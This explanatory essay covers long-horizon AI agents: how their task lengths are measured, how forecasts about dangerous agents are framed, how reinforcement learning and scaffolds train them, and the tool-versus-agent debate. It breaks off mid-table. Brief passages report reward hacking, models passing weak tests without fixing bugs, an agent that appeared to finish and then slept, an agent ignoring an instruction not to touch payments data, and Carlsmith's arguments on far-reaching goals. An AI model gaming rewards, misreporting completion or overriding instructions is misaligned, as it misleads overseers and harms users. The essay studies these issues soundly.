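# Long-horizon AI agents: why developers build them and how to judge when they become dangerous

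## What a long-horizon agent is, and what a forecast about one must state

A long-horizon AI agent is an AI model that works through a long task with little human help, choosing an action, carrying it out with software tools, and using the result to choose the next. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI developer Anthropic, found that programming accounted for nearly half of the actions its customers' agents took with tools, more than any other use. Counting actions gives extra weight to work with many steps, such as programming. An agent that can finish a week of programming unaided might also be able to break into a computer network, so researchers try to forecast when agents will become dangerous. Many of these forecasts are too ambiguous to check against evidence, because "long horizon" has several meanings and "dangerous" even more.

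### One run, step by step

An OpenAI employee gave an agent an empty project folder and asked it to build a design tool in which several people can lay out screens together. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* reports that the agent ran for about 25 hours without interruption, used about 13 million tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write) and produced about 30,000 lines of code. The employee called the result testable but not ready for real users. OpenAI sells Codex and chose to publicise this single run, so the example is a good illustration of how such work goes but doesn't show how often it succeeds.

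The *model* in this run was GPT-5.3-Codex, a language model, which takes in text and produces text but cannot open a file by itself. The *scaffold*, or harness, is the software around the model that shows it the project, executes its commands and returns the output. A *tool call* is a command that the model writes out for the scaffold to execute, such as "run the tests". In the design-tool run, the model planned, edited code, called tools to build and test it, read the errors, fixed them, updated its notes and repeated the cycle. Hannah Moran of Anthropic defined agents as "models using tools in a loop" (quoted in Willison 2025). Anthropic also separates agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the sequence of steps beforehand. For example, a program that passes every invoice through the same four model calls is a workflow, no matter how long it runs.

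GPT-5.3-Codex is a *reasoning model*, which means its developer trained it to write out intermediate steps before it answers or acts. Developers produce much of this behaviour through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training procedure adjusts it towards whatever scored well.

A model's *context window* is the limit on how much text it can take in at once. A day of work exceeds that limit, so the employee kept four files outside the window for the agent to reread: a specification, a plan divided into milestones, instructions for working through the plan, and a log of decisions. Each milestone had its own checks, and the agent had to fix any failure before moving on. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, warns against confusing three properties. Long horizon is a property of the task, long context is a property of the model,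 and long-term memory is a property of the whole system. A model with a small window can complete a long task if the scaffold keeps summarising. If each session starts blank, nothing carries over from the day before, however large the window is.

The survey also reports that the same model completes longer tasks in a better scaffold. That is a good reason to define the agent as the model and scaffold together, as *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) does, although Chen and colleagues use "agent" only for the model and its prompting. Either way, an agent's boundary can be unclear. In a 12-hour run that OpenAI demonstrated to engineers, for example, Codex started sub-agents to help rewrite a program in another language, and a "watchdog" agent to make sure the work met its requirements.

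### Human time, runtime and the reach of aims

People may call an agent long-horizon because its task would take a person a long time, because the agent itself runs for a long time, or because its goals extend far into the future.

METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, measures a task's length by how long a human expert would take to complete it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's "time horizon" as the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. The time horizon measures difficulty, and METR says it does not mean how long an agent can act on its own. A long task must also be one that can't be split into independent parts. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one, whereas debugging a system in which each repair exposes the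 next fault is a long task. METR's expert is new to the project and will need more time than someone who works on it every day.

Suppose an agent takes forty minutes to do a job that would take a programmer eight hours. It could accurately be called either a forty-minute agent or an eight-hour agent, so a forecast could be off by a factor of twelve if it doesn't specify which measure it uses. A gap of roughly this size is plausible. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that agents took 88.3% less time than people on tasks that both completed, a rate at which eight hours of work would take about 56 minutes.

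The gap can be much wider. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch developed with METR, agents rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours at a cost of $251, and its best versions passed all but one of 2,001 tests. Epoch believes that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. In forty-hour weeks, that makes the agent somewhere between 6 and 49 times faster, and the width of that range is a reminder that human time is itself often an estimate. (The model may also have met gotree's code in training. Epoch screened for memorisation and doubts that it explains the results, but cannot rule out that it helped.)

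Agents are sometimes slower than people. On the everyday web tasks in *ClawBench* (2026), people took a median of 266 seconds, compared with 593 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 621 for Qwen 3.5.

So a long runtime is poor evidence of ability, and sometimes it is evidence of the opposite. In *BIABench* (2026), which tests agents on the analysis of biological images, runs that scored close to zero took a median of 21 minutes, while good runs took 10. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave agents 222 tasks, each with an added instruction to work for a set period. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, but in 14 of the 158 runs whose transcripts they could classify, it had appeared to finish and then slept. Claude Fable 5.1, asked to work sixteen times longer on the same task, worked 1.9 times longer and mostly stopped when it considered the job done.

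Total runtime also misleads because it adds together the hours of agents working in parallel. OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026 the heaviest 1% of Codex users inside the company were generating more than 60 hours of agent work a day. OpenAI (2026) later reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday among its research staff. Both figures measure volume of use, and thousands of trivial tasks could produce them.

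The two kinds of measurement give very different figures for Anthropic's models. Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code, its programming agent, lasted about 45 seconds, and that in early January 2026 only one turn in a thousand ran longer than about 45 minutes. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours. These figures are compatible because METR measured the difficulty of tasks by how long they take humans, with nobody interrupting the agent, while Anthropic timed the agent itself, including turns cut short when users interrupted or the agent stopped to ask a question.

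How far ahead an agent's aims reach is separate from how long it works. One of the largest MirrorCode tasks kept an agent busy for 19 days, but an agent could do that while aiming only to pass the tests at the end. Another could answer an email in under a minute while aiming to increase its employer's profits ten years later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls far-reaching aims "beyond-episode goals", where an episode is roughly the period over which training directly penalises a model for neglecting the results of its actions. Training can produce such goals without anyone making a mistake. For example, a company that wants long-term profit might reward a model today for decisions that look good for long-term profit, and the model that earns the most reward may be one that actually pursues it.

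Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that reinforcement learning over many sequential steps seems likely to give a model longer-term aims by default, though he allows that short-sightedness may be easier to instil and check for than other properties of a model's objectives. His claim rests on argument rather than measurement, and timing how long an agent runs or charting the length of the tasks it can complete cannot settle it.

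### Reasoning is not yet planning

An agent can reason carefully at every step and still reach a dead end. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) describes step-by-step reasoning as a greedy rule that always takes the action that looks best now. Planning means comparing possible futures before committing to one. Suppose a shortcut earns 2 points at once and nothing afterwards, while a slower start earns 1 point and then 10. The greedy rule takes the shortcut because 2 is more than 1, but a planner compares the totals, 2 and 11, and takes the slower start. According to the paper, planning requires looking ahead, letting the value of later outcomes count towards the earlier choice, and committing only to the next action so that the agent can think again afterwards.

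The greedy rule, which takes the highest-scoring action at each step, provably guarantees no minimum reward. For any scoring rule that prefers one action to another, someone can construct an environment in which following the scores earns nothing and the best sequence of actions earns an arbitrarily large reward. Keeping several candidate paths open does not help in the worst case if the same scores rank them. In some environments, however, looking one step ahead is enough to find the best path.

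Their experiments used questions that an agent answers by following links through a network of facts. Every network contained a correct path, and the researchers changed only the rule for choosing the next link. As the paths grew longer, greedy choice lost accuracy quickly and lookahead lost it more slowly. Most of the lost accuracy came from the first step. When the researchers forced a correct first step, the rules did equally well, and when they forced a tempting wrong one, every rule failed.

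The proof does not show that current agents cannot plan, because it allows the step-by-step scores to contain no information about what comes later. If each score already reflected everything that would follow, picking the highest would be right, and reinforcement learning on long tasks pushes a model toward such scores. Wang and colleagues accept that this training builds long-range decisions into the model, but they object that it provides no way to revise an early commitment during the run. However, a reasoning model can also look ahead by writing out what would happen under each option before it acts. The diagnostic experiments also ran by default on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The distinction is sound as a definition, but whether the agents of late 2026 fail to plan in this sense remains untested. The definition does help in reading accounts like the one of the design-tool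 run, where the agent had a plan file. A list of milestones sets out one path, and it would count as planning in this sense only if the agent had compared that path with others.

### Turning a slogan into a forecast

The claim "dangerous agents by 2028" is hard to prove wrong. If an agent does something alarming in a laboratory test, the person who made the claim can say it came true. If little happens outside the laboratory, they can say they only meant that agents could be dangerous.

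A forecast must first name the capability it predicts. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives separate dates for an "Automated Coder", meaning full automation of coding, and for superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has a different target again. These dates are for different events, so it is a mistake to treat them as competing forecasts. For dangerous agents, the capability might be attacking a computer network unaided. Its difficulty should be given as the time the task would take a person, since an agent's runtime is a poor measure of difficulty.

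A forecast must also state a success rate and whether the agent gets one attempt or many. Retries help less than the success rate alone would suggest, because attempts at the same task are not independent. If they were, an agent with a 50% chance of success would succeed at least once in five tries 97% of the time. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If an attacker's targets followed that pattern, unlimited retries would help with some of them, but about a third would stay out of reach.

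A forecast must also state the setting in which agents are tested. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, which is not true of most jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated success on research tasks that its own staff had delegated to agents. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. The rise may reflect researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate, a caution from OpenAI that Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la…* (2026) reported. Success also varied by type of work. In October, agents succeeded on 79% of jobs monitoring training runs and 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

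A forecast must state who has the agent, because developers use models in-house that the public may get later or never. In the poll that Infobae reported, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the company's latest internal model, which may not be the one on sale, to the help of a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. METR publishes a time horizon only once a model is public, and it skips some models, so its chart can lag behind what developers already have.

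"By 2028" could mean before 2028 begins or before it ends. That one-year difference matters when a success rate can double in seven months.

Finally, many forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The AI Futures Project says that its dates are conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies impose a pause, a late arrival does not refute such a forecast, because its condition was not met. Calculating the overall probability also requires estimating how likely a slowdown is and how likely the event would be if one occurred. For example, if there is a 70% chance of no slowdown, a 40% chance of the event in that case and a 10% chance otherwise, the overall probability is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 31%.

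With these repairs the slogan might become the following, in which the 40% is a placeholder and not an estimate:

> Before 1 January 2029, an AI agent from any developer, released or not, will take control of an isolated copy of a company's defended network in at least 10 of 20 separate attempts, with no human help after the first instruction. Security specialists will have judged beforehand that the job would take a skilled person at least 40 hours. An outside evaluator will publish the result by 30 June 2029. The probability of this is 40% if no law or agreement halts frontier training for more than three months before the deadline.

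Someone can check whether this forecast came true and score it. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The forecaster would score 0.36 if an agent succeeds and 0.16 if none does. A forecast this precise can resolve as false even when the danger is real, because a developer might have such an agent and let no outsider test it. The forecast also covers only ability. Whether an agent would attack a network without being told to depends on its aims, which need a separate forecast.

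## How reasoning models are trained and equipped for long tasks

An attack that would take a security specialist 40 hours may involve hundreds of steps, many of which only work if earlier ones did. This dependence is the simplest reason long tasks are hard for agents. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. Its chance of finishing *n* steps is then *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, the agent has an even chance of finishing about 69 steps, and at 99.9%, about 693.

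Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for length: an agent that succeeds at each step with probability *p* and must finish the whole task with probability *s* can manage about ln *s* / ln *p* steps. Raising *p* from 90% to 99% adds about 62 steps to the task an agent can finish half the time. Raising it from 99% to 99.9%, a gain one tenth the size, adds about 624. At 99%, another half a percentage point doubles the length of task the agent can finish, so scores on short questions can seem to level off while task lengths keep doubling. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the tasks an agent can manage. At 99% per step, an agent that must succeed 80% of the time can manage only 22 steps.

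### When one error leads to another

The formula doesn't account for errors that the agent fixes. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but notices and fixes 90% of those errors leaves an unfixed error on only 0.1% of steps, which brings its even-odds length back up to 693 steps. A programming agent can do this by running its tests after every change. The formula also leaves out errors that cause further errors. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a database agent that builds an early table without filtering out deleted records. Every later query that reuses the table can be written correctly and still return an inflated figure.

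Sinha and colleagues studied such errors with a task too simple for bad planning to cause failure. A model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn it gets one word and must add that word's number to a running total. All but the two smallest of seven models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when answering without intermediate reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors by turn 15. This implies an average accuracy of no more than about 95.5% per turn.

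Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. To separate the effect of the text's length from that of the mistakes in it, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even with a flawless history, so length alone did some harm. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Models with over 200 billion parameters handled a long, flawless history almost perfectly but still did worse after a faulty one. This may be because language models learn to continue a text plausibly, and another mistake is a plausible continuation of a text that already contains many.

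Qwen3's reasoning models did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning (RL) may have shifted them from continuing the text towards getting the answer right. Or they may have started fresh each turn, since their context no longer held their earlier reasoning and their new reasoning did not refer to old answers. Models without reasoning also improved when the researchers deleted the history, which supports the second explanation.

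Reasoning also let models do far more within a single turn. Large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not add up a list of more than six words at once without writing out steps. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176 words at 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. The task is artificial, since a sum can be worked out in any order, there is only one correct plan, and the scoring gives no credit for correcting a mistake. Sinha and colleagues consider success on this task necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks.

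### Training on results

Early agents got their loop of thinking and acting from a prompt. In ReAct, a method from 2022, the model follows a prompt to write a thought, choose an action, read the result and write its next thought, with no change to the model itself. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, tested ReAct on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that an agent carries out through text, such as finding an object and heating it. ReAct raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 4.1% to 12.8%, while training the same model with a standard form of RL raised it to 72.8%.

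In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) surveys 69 papers to trace how reinforcement learning came to be used for agents. In 2022 and 2023, developers rewarded a model for responses that a second model, trained on people's preferences, rated highly. They then found that mathematics problems don't require a second model, because a program can compare the final answer with the known one. Trained with rewards of this kind, DeepSeek-R1 learned to write out long chains of reasoning. Developers have since extended the method to agents that browse, use tools and write code, where the check might be whether a program passes its tests.

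A common training rule, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and scores each attempt against the others. If attempt *i* earns reward *R*ᵢ, its score is

> *A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the group's mean reward and σ is the standard deviation. Suppose that two attempts out of eight succeed and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success scores about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then adjusts the model's parameters roughly in the direction

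> Σᵢ *A*ᵢ Σₜ ∇ log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)

where π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) is the probability the model gave to the action it took at step *t* of that attempt, in the situation it was in, and ∇ stands for the change in parameters that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. In plain terms, every action in a successful attempt becomes more likely and every action in a failed attempt becomes less likely. A cap stops any one update from shifting the probabilities too far. If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Longer tasks have lower success rates, so this happens more often with them.

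### One reward for hundreds of actions

The score *A*ᵢ is the same at every step of an attempt. If an agent makes 289 sensible moves and then deletes the wrong file, training makes all 290 moves less likely. Working out which actions deserve credit or blame is called the *credit-assignment problem*. The problem is tolerable when a model writes one answer to a mathematics problem, but a run on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, can take from 20 to more than 100 turns, according to Zhang.

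Wang, Yan and colleagues looked at cases in their ALFWorld training where the model took the same action in the same situation in different attempts. At the peak, over 40% of these actions earned credit in some attempts and blame in others, depending on what happened afterwards. Opposite adjustments cancel out, and less than a fifth of the learning signal survived. Between 39% and 47% of attempts completed at least one subgoal before failing. GRPO gives these attempts the same score as an attempt that achieved nothing, so the model gets no credit for the subgoals it completed. The researchers say that these attempts contributed no learning signal, but this overstates the problem, because GRPO gives a failed attempt a negative score whenever another attempt in its group succeeds.

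An older remedy is to train a second model, called a critic, to estimate the chance of success from each situation. An action earns credit if it raises that estimate. *GraphHCA* (2026) points out that training a critic the size of a language model takes a lot of compute, and that rare rewards make the critic harder to train. In the ALFWorld experiments, training with a critic did much worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model but slightly better on a 7-billion-parameter model, where the success rates were 80.4% with the critic and 77.6% with GRPO.

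Sometimes no method can determine from a log how much credit each action should get. Zhang proves this with an abstract case. A practical version might be an agent that happens to use command A whenever a server is idle and command B whenever it is busy. The agent always succeeds, but the log doesn't record whether the server was idle or busy. A may work on any server and B only on busy ones, or B may work on any server and A only on idle ones. The log would be the same in both cases, so no one could tell which command is better from the log alone. Finding out requires restoring the server to the same state and trying both.

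### Rewards along the way

Developers can try to reward good steps directly. In mathematics, researchers have labelled a step as correct if enough of the solutions that continue from it reach the right answer, then trained a *process reward model* on these labels to score new steps. This method takes far more resources with agents, because each continuation may require restarting a virtual computer or repeating real calls to a website.

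Wang, Yan and colleagues instead used milestones that a program can detect, such as the agent picking up the object it needs. Their method, BEACON, splits each attempt at its milestones and rewards the actions leading up to each one, giving less to earlier actions. An action ten steps before a milestone gets about 60% of the reward given to the action that reaches it. BEACON also compares each action only with actions from other attempts that reached the same milestone, so a mistake near the end does not reduce the credit for a good start. It adds this local score to the GRPO score for the whole attempt. The table gives success rates on ALFWorld for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

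| Method | All tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| ReAct prompt | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| RL with a critic (PPO) | 54.4% | 47.4% |
| RL with group scores (GRPO) | 72.8% | 53.5% |
| RL comparing repeated situations (GiGPO) | 86.1% | 79.5% |
| RL with milestones (BEACON) | 91.4% | 92.9% |

"Long" here means that the shortest solution takes more than seven actions, though a day of programming takes far more. A model trained to imitate perfect runs reached only 43%, so the gain does not come from copying solutions. It does depend on an environment in which a program can recognise progress, and a program can check whether a potato has been heated much more easily than it can judge a half-finished software design.

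GiGPO needs no milestones because it compares the actions that different attempts took from the same situation. Shared situations become scarce as long attempts diverge. Other methods that *VICT* (2026) surveys create them deliberately by branching several continuations from one point. Because assigning credit to smaller parts of an attempt is also noisier, *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines scores for the whole attempt with scores for single steps. It weights the two at each step according to how low a probability the model assigned to its own response.

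Rewarding single steps also gives a model more chances for *reward hacking*, or getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. If training adds up the rewards for all later steps, a model can raise its score by adding safe-looking steps that contribute nothing. PURE, a method in Zhang's survey, instead uses the lowest of those rewards, so good steps can't make up for a bad one.

### The cost of practice

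RL for agents needs many tasks, each with an environment where the agent can act and a program that checks the result. *FrontierSmith* (2026) describes how to generate open-ended coding problems automatically. On these problems, an agent built with Anthropic's Claude SDK averaged 113 turns and 6.3 million tokens per attempt. A GRPO group of eight attempts at that length would use about 50 million tokens to produce one set of scores for one task. Checking every turn of just one attempt, by running four continuations from each, would require another 452 partial attempts.

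The generated problems are also easy to build, because each takes text as input and returns a program's output. To train an agent on a large software project or a cloud system, a developer would also have to supply an environment that resets to exactly the same state for each attempt. Developers can economise by starting with a shorter time limit. *KLong* (2026) trains an agent in stages that allow it two, then four, then six hours.

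The checks can be faulty too. Chen and colleagues cite research suggesting that a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench came from weak tests or from solutions that had leaked into the training data. A model trained against a weak test can earn its reward without fixing the bug.

### What the scaffold adds

When a run becomes too long for the context window, scaffolds often replace older text with a summary, a technique called *compaction*. *Self-Credit* (2026) has the model compact its own context during RL, so it practices working from its own summaries. MEM1, a training method that *KLong* describes, trains agents whose memory stays the same size however long the task is.

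Summaries lose information. Wang, Bai and colleagues describe an agent that scrolls through a list of a project's contributors and loses the earlier entries once they drop out of its window. A larger window would have helped that agent, but not another that was told never to touch a company's payments data and later proposed deleting an index on the payments tables. It had stopped following the instruction, though the instruction was still in its window. The running-total experiments suggest that cutting old text can help if it removes past mistakes, so a good summary would keep the instructions and leave out the mistakes.

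External memory, such as the plan and log files in OpenAI's design-tool run, lets an agent look up what its window no longer contains. Sub-agents also help an agent get around the limit, because each one starts with an empty window, works on part of the job and returns a result without the thousands of lines that led to it. This suits work that can be split into parts but does little for a chain of dependent steps. In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that a majority vote among parallel answers barely increased the number of steps a model could manage. Sub-agents also make training harder, since one agent's message changes what another does, and the training method must divide credit among agents as well as steps.

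Scaffolds also let an agent retry after a failure. Retries work when the agent can see that something failed and can undo it. Some agents never notice that a click failed and keep repeating it. An agent that deletes the backup before it has finished moving a database can't restore from it if the move fails. Chen and colleagues report that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by rereading it without outside evidence, so a retry is likely to help most when a test result or error message provides new information.

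Chen and colleagues say that measuring how much of an agent's ability comes from the model and how much from the scaffold is still an open problem. A forecast based only on new model releases could therefore miss gains from better scaffolds.

### Why developers train reasoning and action together

An agent needs reasoning to interpret the results of its actions. *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-V3.1 with and without reasoning on household tasks, science experiments and online shopping. The model averaged 75.3 points out of 100 with reasoning and 52.3 without it. When a command fails, a reasoning model can work out, before it acts again, whether the command, the plan or an earlier assumption was wrong.

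Actions in turn produce results that developers can use to train reasoning. A model can test its explanation for a program's crash by changing the suspect line and running the program again. If the crash stops, the reward strengthens both the change and the reasoning that led to it. Developers can therefore train reasoning on checkable problems well beyond mathematics. But this training does not guarantee good reasoning. Zhang describes an experiment in which agents given one reward per run settled into repeating safe behaviour.

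### Whether the agents plan

A model that reasons better might still fail to plan, which means comparing possible futures before committing to one. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues added traps to their link-following questions. These were first moves that scored well immediately but led somewhere bad. Greedy choice, which picks the highest-scoring move at each step, took the trap 55.6% of the time and recovered from its first error in only 5.4% of cases. Keeping several high-scoring paths open raised the trap rate to 71.9%, although recovery also rose, to 11.4%. Their planner, FLARE, simulates three moves ahead by default and plans again after each move. It took the trap 17.8% of the time, but still recovered from its first error in only 29.7% of cases.

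The same study contains evidence that RL can provide much of the benefit of a separate planner. On ALFWorld, an agent using ReAct succeeded on 61.3% of tasks, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. An agent trained by RL to think before acting reached 77.4% without a planner. Wang, Wu and colleagues object that such an agent cannot revise its early commitments, but if so, this barely lowered its success rate on this benchmark.

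*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* tests agents in more realistic settings. Wang, Bai and colleagues collected more than 3,100 runs on web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened tasks by inserting extra necessary steps or by joining several tasks into one. The main comparison used GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. Success rates tended to stay steady or fall slowly at first and then drop sharply, very early for web tasks and later for databases and operating systems. A constant chance of error per subtask would produce the largest drops at the start, so this pattern suggests errors become more likely as tasks grow.

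To find out why runs failed, the researchers had a language model sort the failures into seven overlapping types. Its labels agreed well with one human annotator's on 40 runs. The researchers conclude that planning errors and forgetting become dominant as tasks get longer, and that larger models alone are unlikely to solve the problem. However, their "planning error" category includes mistakes such as a wrong command option or a syntax error, which have little to do with weighing possible futures. They also lengthened the web and robot tasks by joining independent tasks, which tests whether an agent can keep several jobs in order more than whether it can plan a single long one.

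Si and colleagues trained a separate planner, EAGLET, which writes an overall plan before the agent starts. Stronger models gained fewer points from these plans: the average score rose by 19.9 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 6.7 for GPT-4.1 and 3.6 for GPT-5. This is partly because stronger models had less room to improve. As a share of the points each model was missing, the gain fell only from 33% for Llama to 27% for GPT-4.1 and 23% for GPT-5.

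None of these experiments tested the agents of late 2026. Claude Opus 4.7's reconstruction of a 16,000-line program shows that newer agents can finish work far longer than anything in ALFWorld, but not whether the agent planned well or made many mistakes and repaired them. The difference may matter little for predicting what agents can do when mistakes can be repaired. It could matter more for an agent attacking a live network, which might get no second try after setting off an alarm.

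### From checkable tasks to judgement

RL has the clearest signal where a program can recognise success, but much skilled work can't be checked this way. Zhang gives the examples of choosing a search query, which may look good or bad only once the results arrive, and of asking a user for clarification, whose value is partly a matter of opinion. Even when the outcome is clear, it can be a poor guide to whether a decision was good. An agent may make the best choice given what it could see and still fail because of something hidden in a database. It may also gather information that doesn't become useful until much later. Most credit-assignment methods do not distinguish these cases from bad decisions. Over enough attempts, luck averages out and the better choice earns more reward, but attempts at a task that lasts for days are expensive, and few tasks of judgement can be repeated under the same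 conditions.

When a program cannot grade the work, developers can ask another language model to do it. That model may have blind spots of its own, and Zhang notes that a model grading its own steps may systematically overrate them. Chen and colleagues warn that if training and evaluation signals are based on the same mistaken idea of progress, an agent can improve on both without getting better at the work.

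Some transfer is plausible, because noticing an error, questioning an assumption and trying another approach are useful in almost any job, and an agent can practise them on code. These studies do not measure how well such habits carry over to work that needs judgement, so poor transfer is a reasonable expectation but not yet a finding. METR's tests on judgement tasks address the question more directly. Poor transfer may do little to limit dangerous capabilities such as breaking into a computer, because a program can check whether the agent got in.

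## Commercial and strategic reasons for building long-horizon agents

Training models on long tasks is expensive, and a developer could avoid much of the cost by selling models that only answer questions and leave people to decide what to do. Researchers argued for years over whether AI would stay in this advisory role, which they called "tool AI". If customers had been content with tools, developers would have had little reason to build systems that act for hours on their own.

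### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed the idea of tool AI in 2011, with Google Maps as his main example. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. Karnofsky argued that programmers can nearly always separate the calculation from the action, so they could build even a very capable AI as a tool.

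The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), argued that agents would outcompete tool AIs for two reasons, one of them economic. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time a process takes, the process can become at most 1/*h* times as fast, however much everything else speeds up. A share-trading program whose human overseer causes half the delay in each decision can never run more than twice as fast as it does now, while a competitor with no overseer has no such limit. The overseer may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with a program's help, strong players at first chose most of the moves themselves. By about 2007, in Gwern's account, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

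The other reason is that being able to act makes a system better at thinking. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to spend on a question and when to look something up will get more out of the same resources. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as capable as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and just report its answer. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also doesn't show that the agent is safe, since an agent that could have only given advice may act instead.

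In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, predicted "comprehensive AI services". A service, as defined on the forum LessWrong, produces a bounded result for a task, such as language translation, with bounded resources and in bounded time. Drexler expected services to take over more and more tasks, including AI research, until together they could do whatever people had imagined a superintelligent agent doing. Agents would be one type of product among many. He argued that an all-purpose agent would offer buyers no compelling advantage, and that competition would give firms little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. He did not think services were safe, since they could empower malicious users or help someone build a dangerous agent.

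Gwern's prediction about products has held up better. AI systems now make the sorts of choices Gwern had in mind: reasoning models vary how long they think, and programming agents choose which files to read and which tests to run. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains the shift by saying that agents make business sense because users want them. Drexler also thought the best way to build broad ability was to combine narrowly skilled components, but developers sell one general model for programming, research and office work.

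But Drexler's description fits the way people use these agents fairly well. The agent that built OpenAI's design tool had a specification, a list of milestones and an end point, so it is both an agent by Gwern's definition and a service by Drexler's. Today's models also learn much of what they know by predicting existing text, before they practise any actions, which is closer to how one would train a tool. The effect of longer tasks is still in dispute. A service is bounded only if somebody sets the bounds, and every extra hour of unattended work leaves the agent with more decisions that nobody specified. An agent told to fix a bug is plainly a service, but one told to raise a product's sales over the next year is harder to classify.

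In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues made a new case for a system that does not act. One part of their proposed "Scientist AI" would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with explicit probabilities. The system would have no goals of its own. Gwern's economic argument applies to it, because somebody else would still have to do the work. However, Bengio and his colleagues also suggest using it as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and the software would block the action if the estimate was too high. A guardrail doesn't have to compete with agents, and a good one might make them easier to sell. But it would have to predict the consequences of a capable agent's actions,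 and it would need extra computing and slow the agent down.

### What a buyer saves by delegating

Suppose a programmer costs $100 an hour and a task would take her eight hours, or $800. An agent attempts the task using $40 of computing, and she spends an hour reviewing the result. Half the time the result is good. The other half, she does the task herself. The expected cost is

> $40 + $100 + 0.5 × $800 = $540

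which saves $260. These prices are invented, but the calculation shows how unreliable an agent can be and still be worth using. Delegating breaks even when the success rate equals the cost of an attempt divided by the cost of doing the task by hand, which here is 140/800, or 17.5%. If failures were independent, letting the agent try a second time before she took over would lower the expected cost to $410. The true gain would be smaller, because agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks.

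A 15-minute task costs $25 if a programmer does it, and the computing for an agent to attempt it costs $1.25 at the same rate. If review still took an hour, delegating the task would cost $113.75 at a 50% success rate, and delegating to even a perfect agent would lose money. With a ten-minute review, the agent would have to succeed about 72% of the time for the buyer to break even. At a 50% success rate, each extra hour of task length saves $50 of the programmer's time and adds $5 of computing, for a net saving of $45. A one-hour review costs $100 regardless of task length, so delegating saves money only on tasks longer than about 2 hours 13 minutes. If review time instead grew in proportion to task length, the buyer would save the same 32.5% at any length.

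However, agents succeed less often on longer tasks, which limits the gain. The table assumes that an agent's chance of success halves with every additional 8 hours of task length, or every additional 16 hours for a better agent, and that review always takes one hour.

| Task length for a person | Cost by hand | Saving with an 8-hour horizon | Saving with a 16-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
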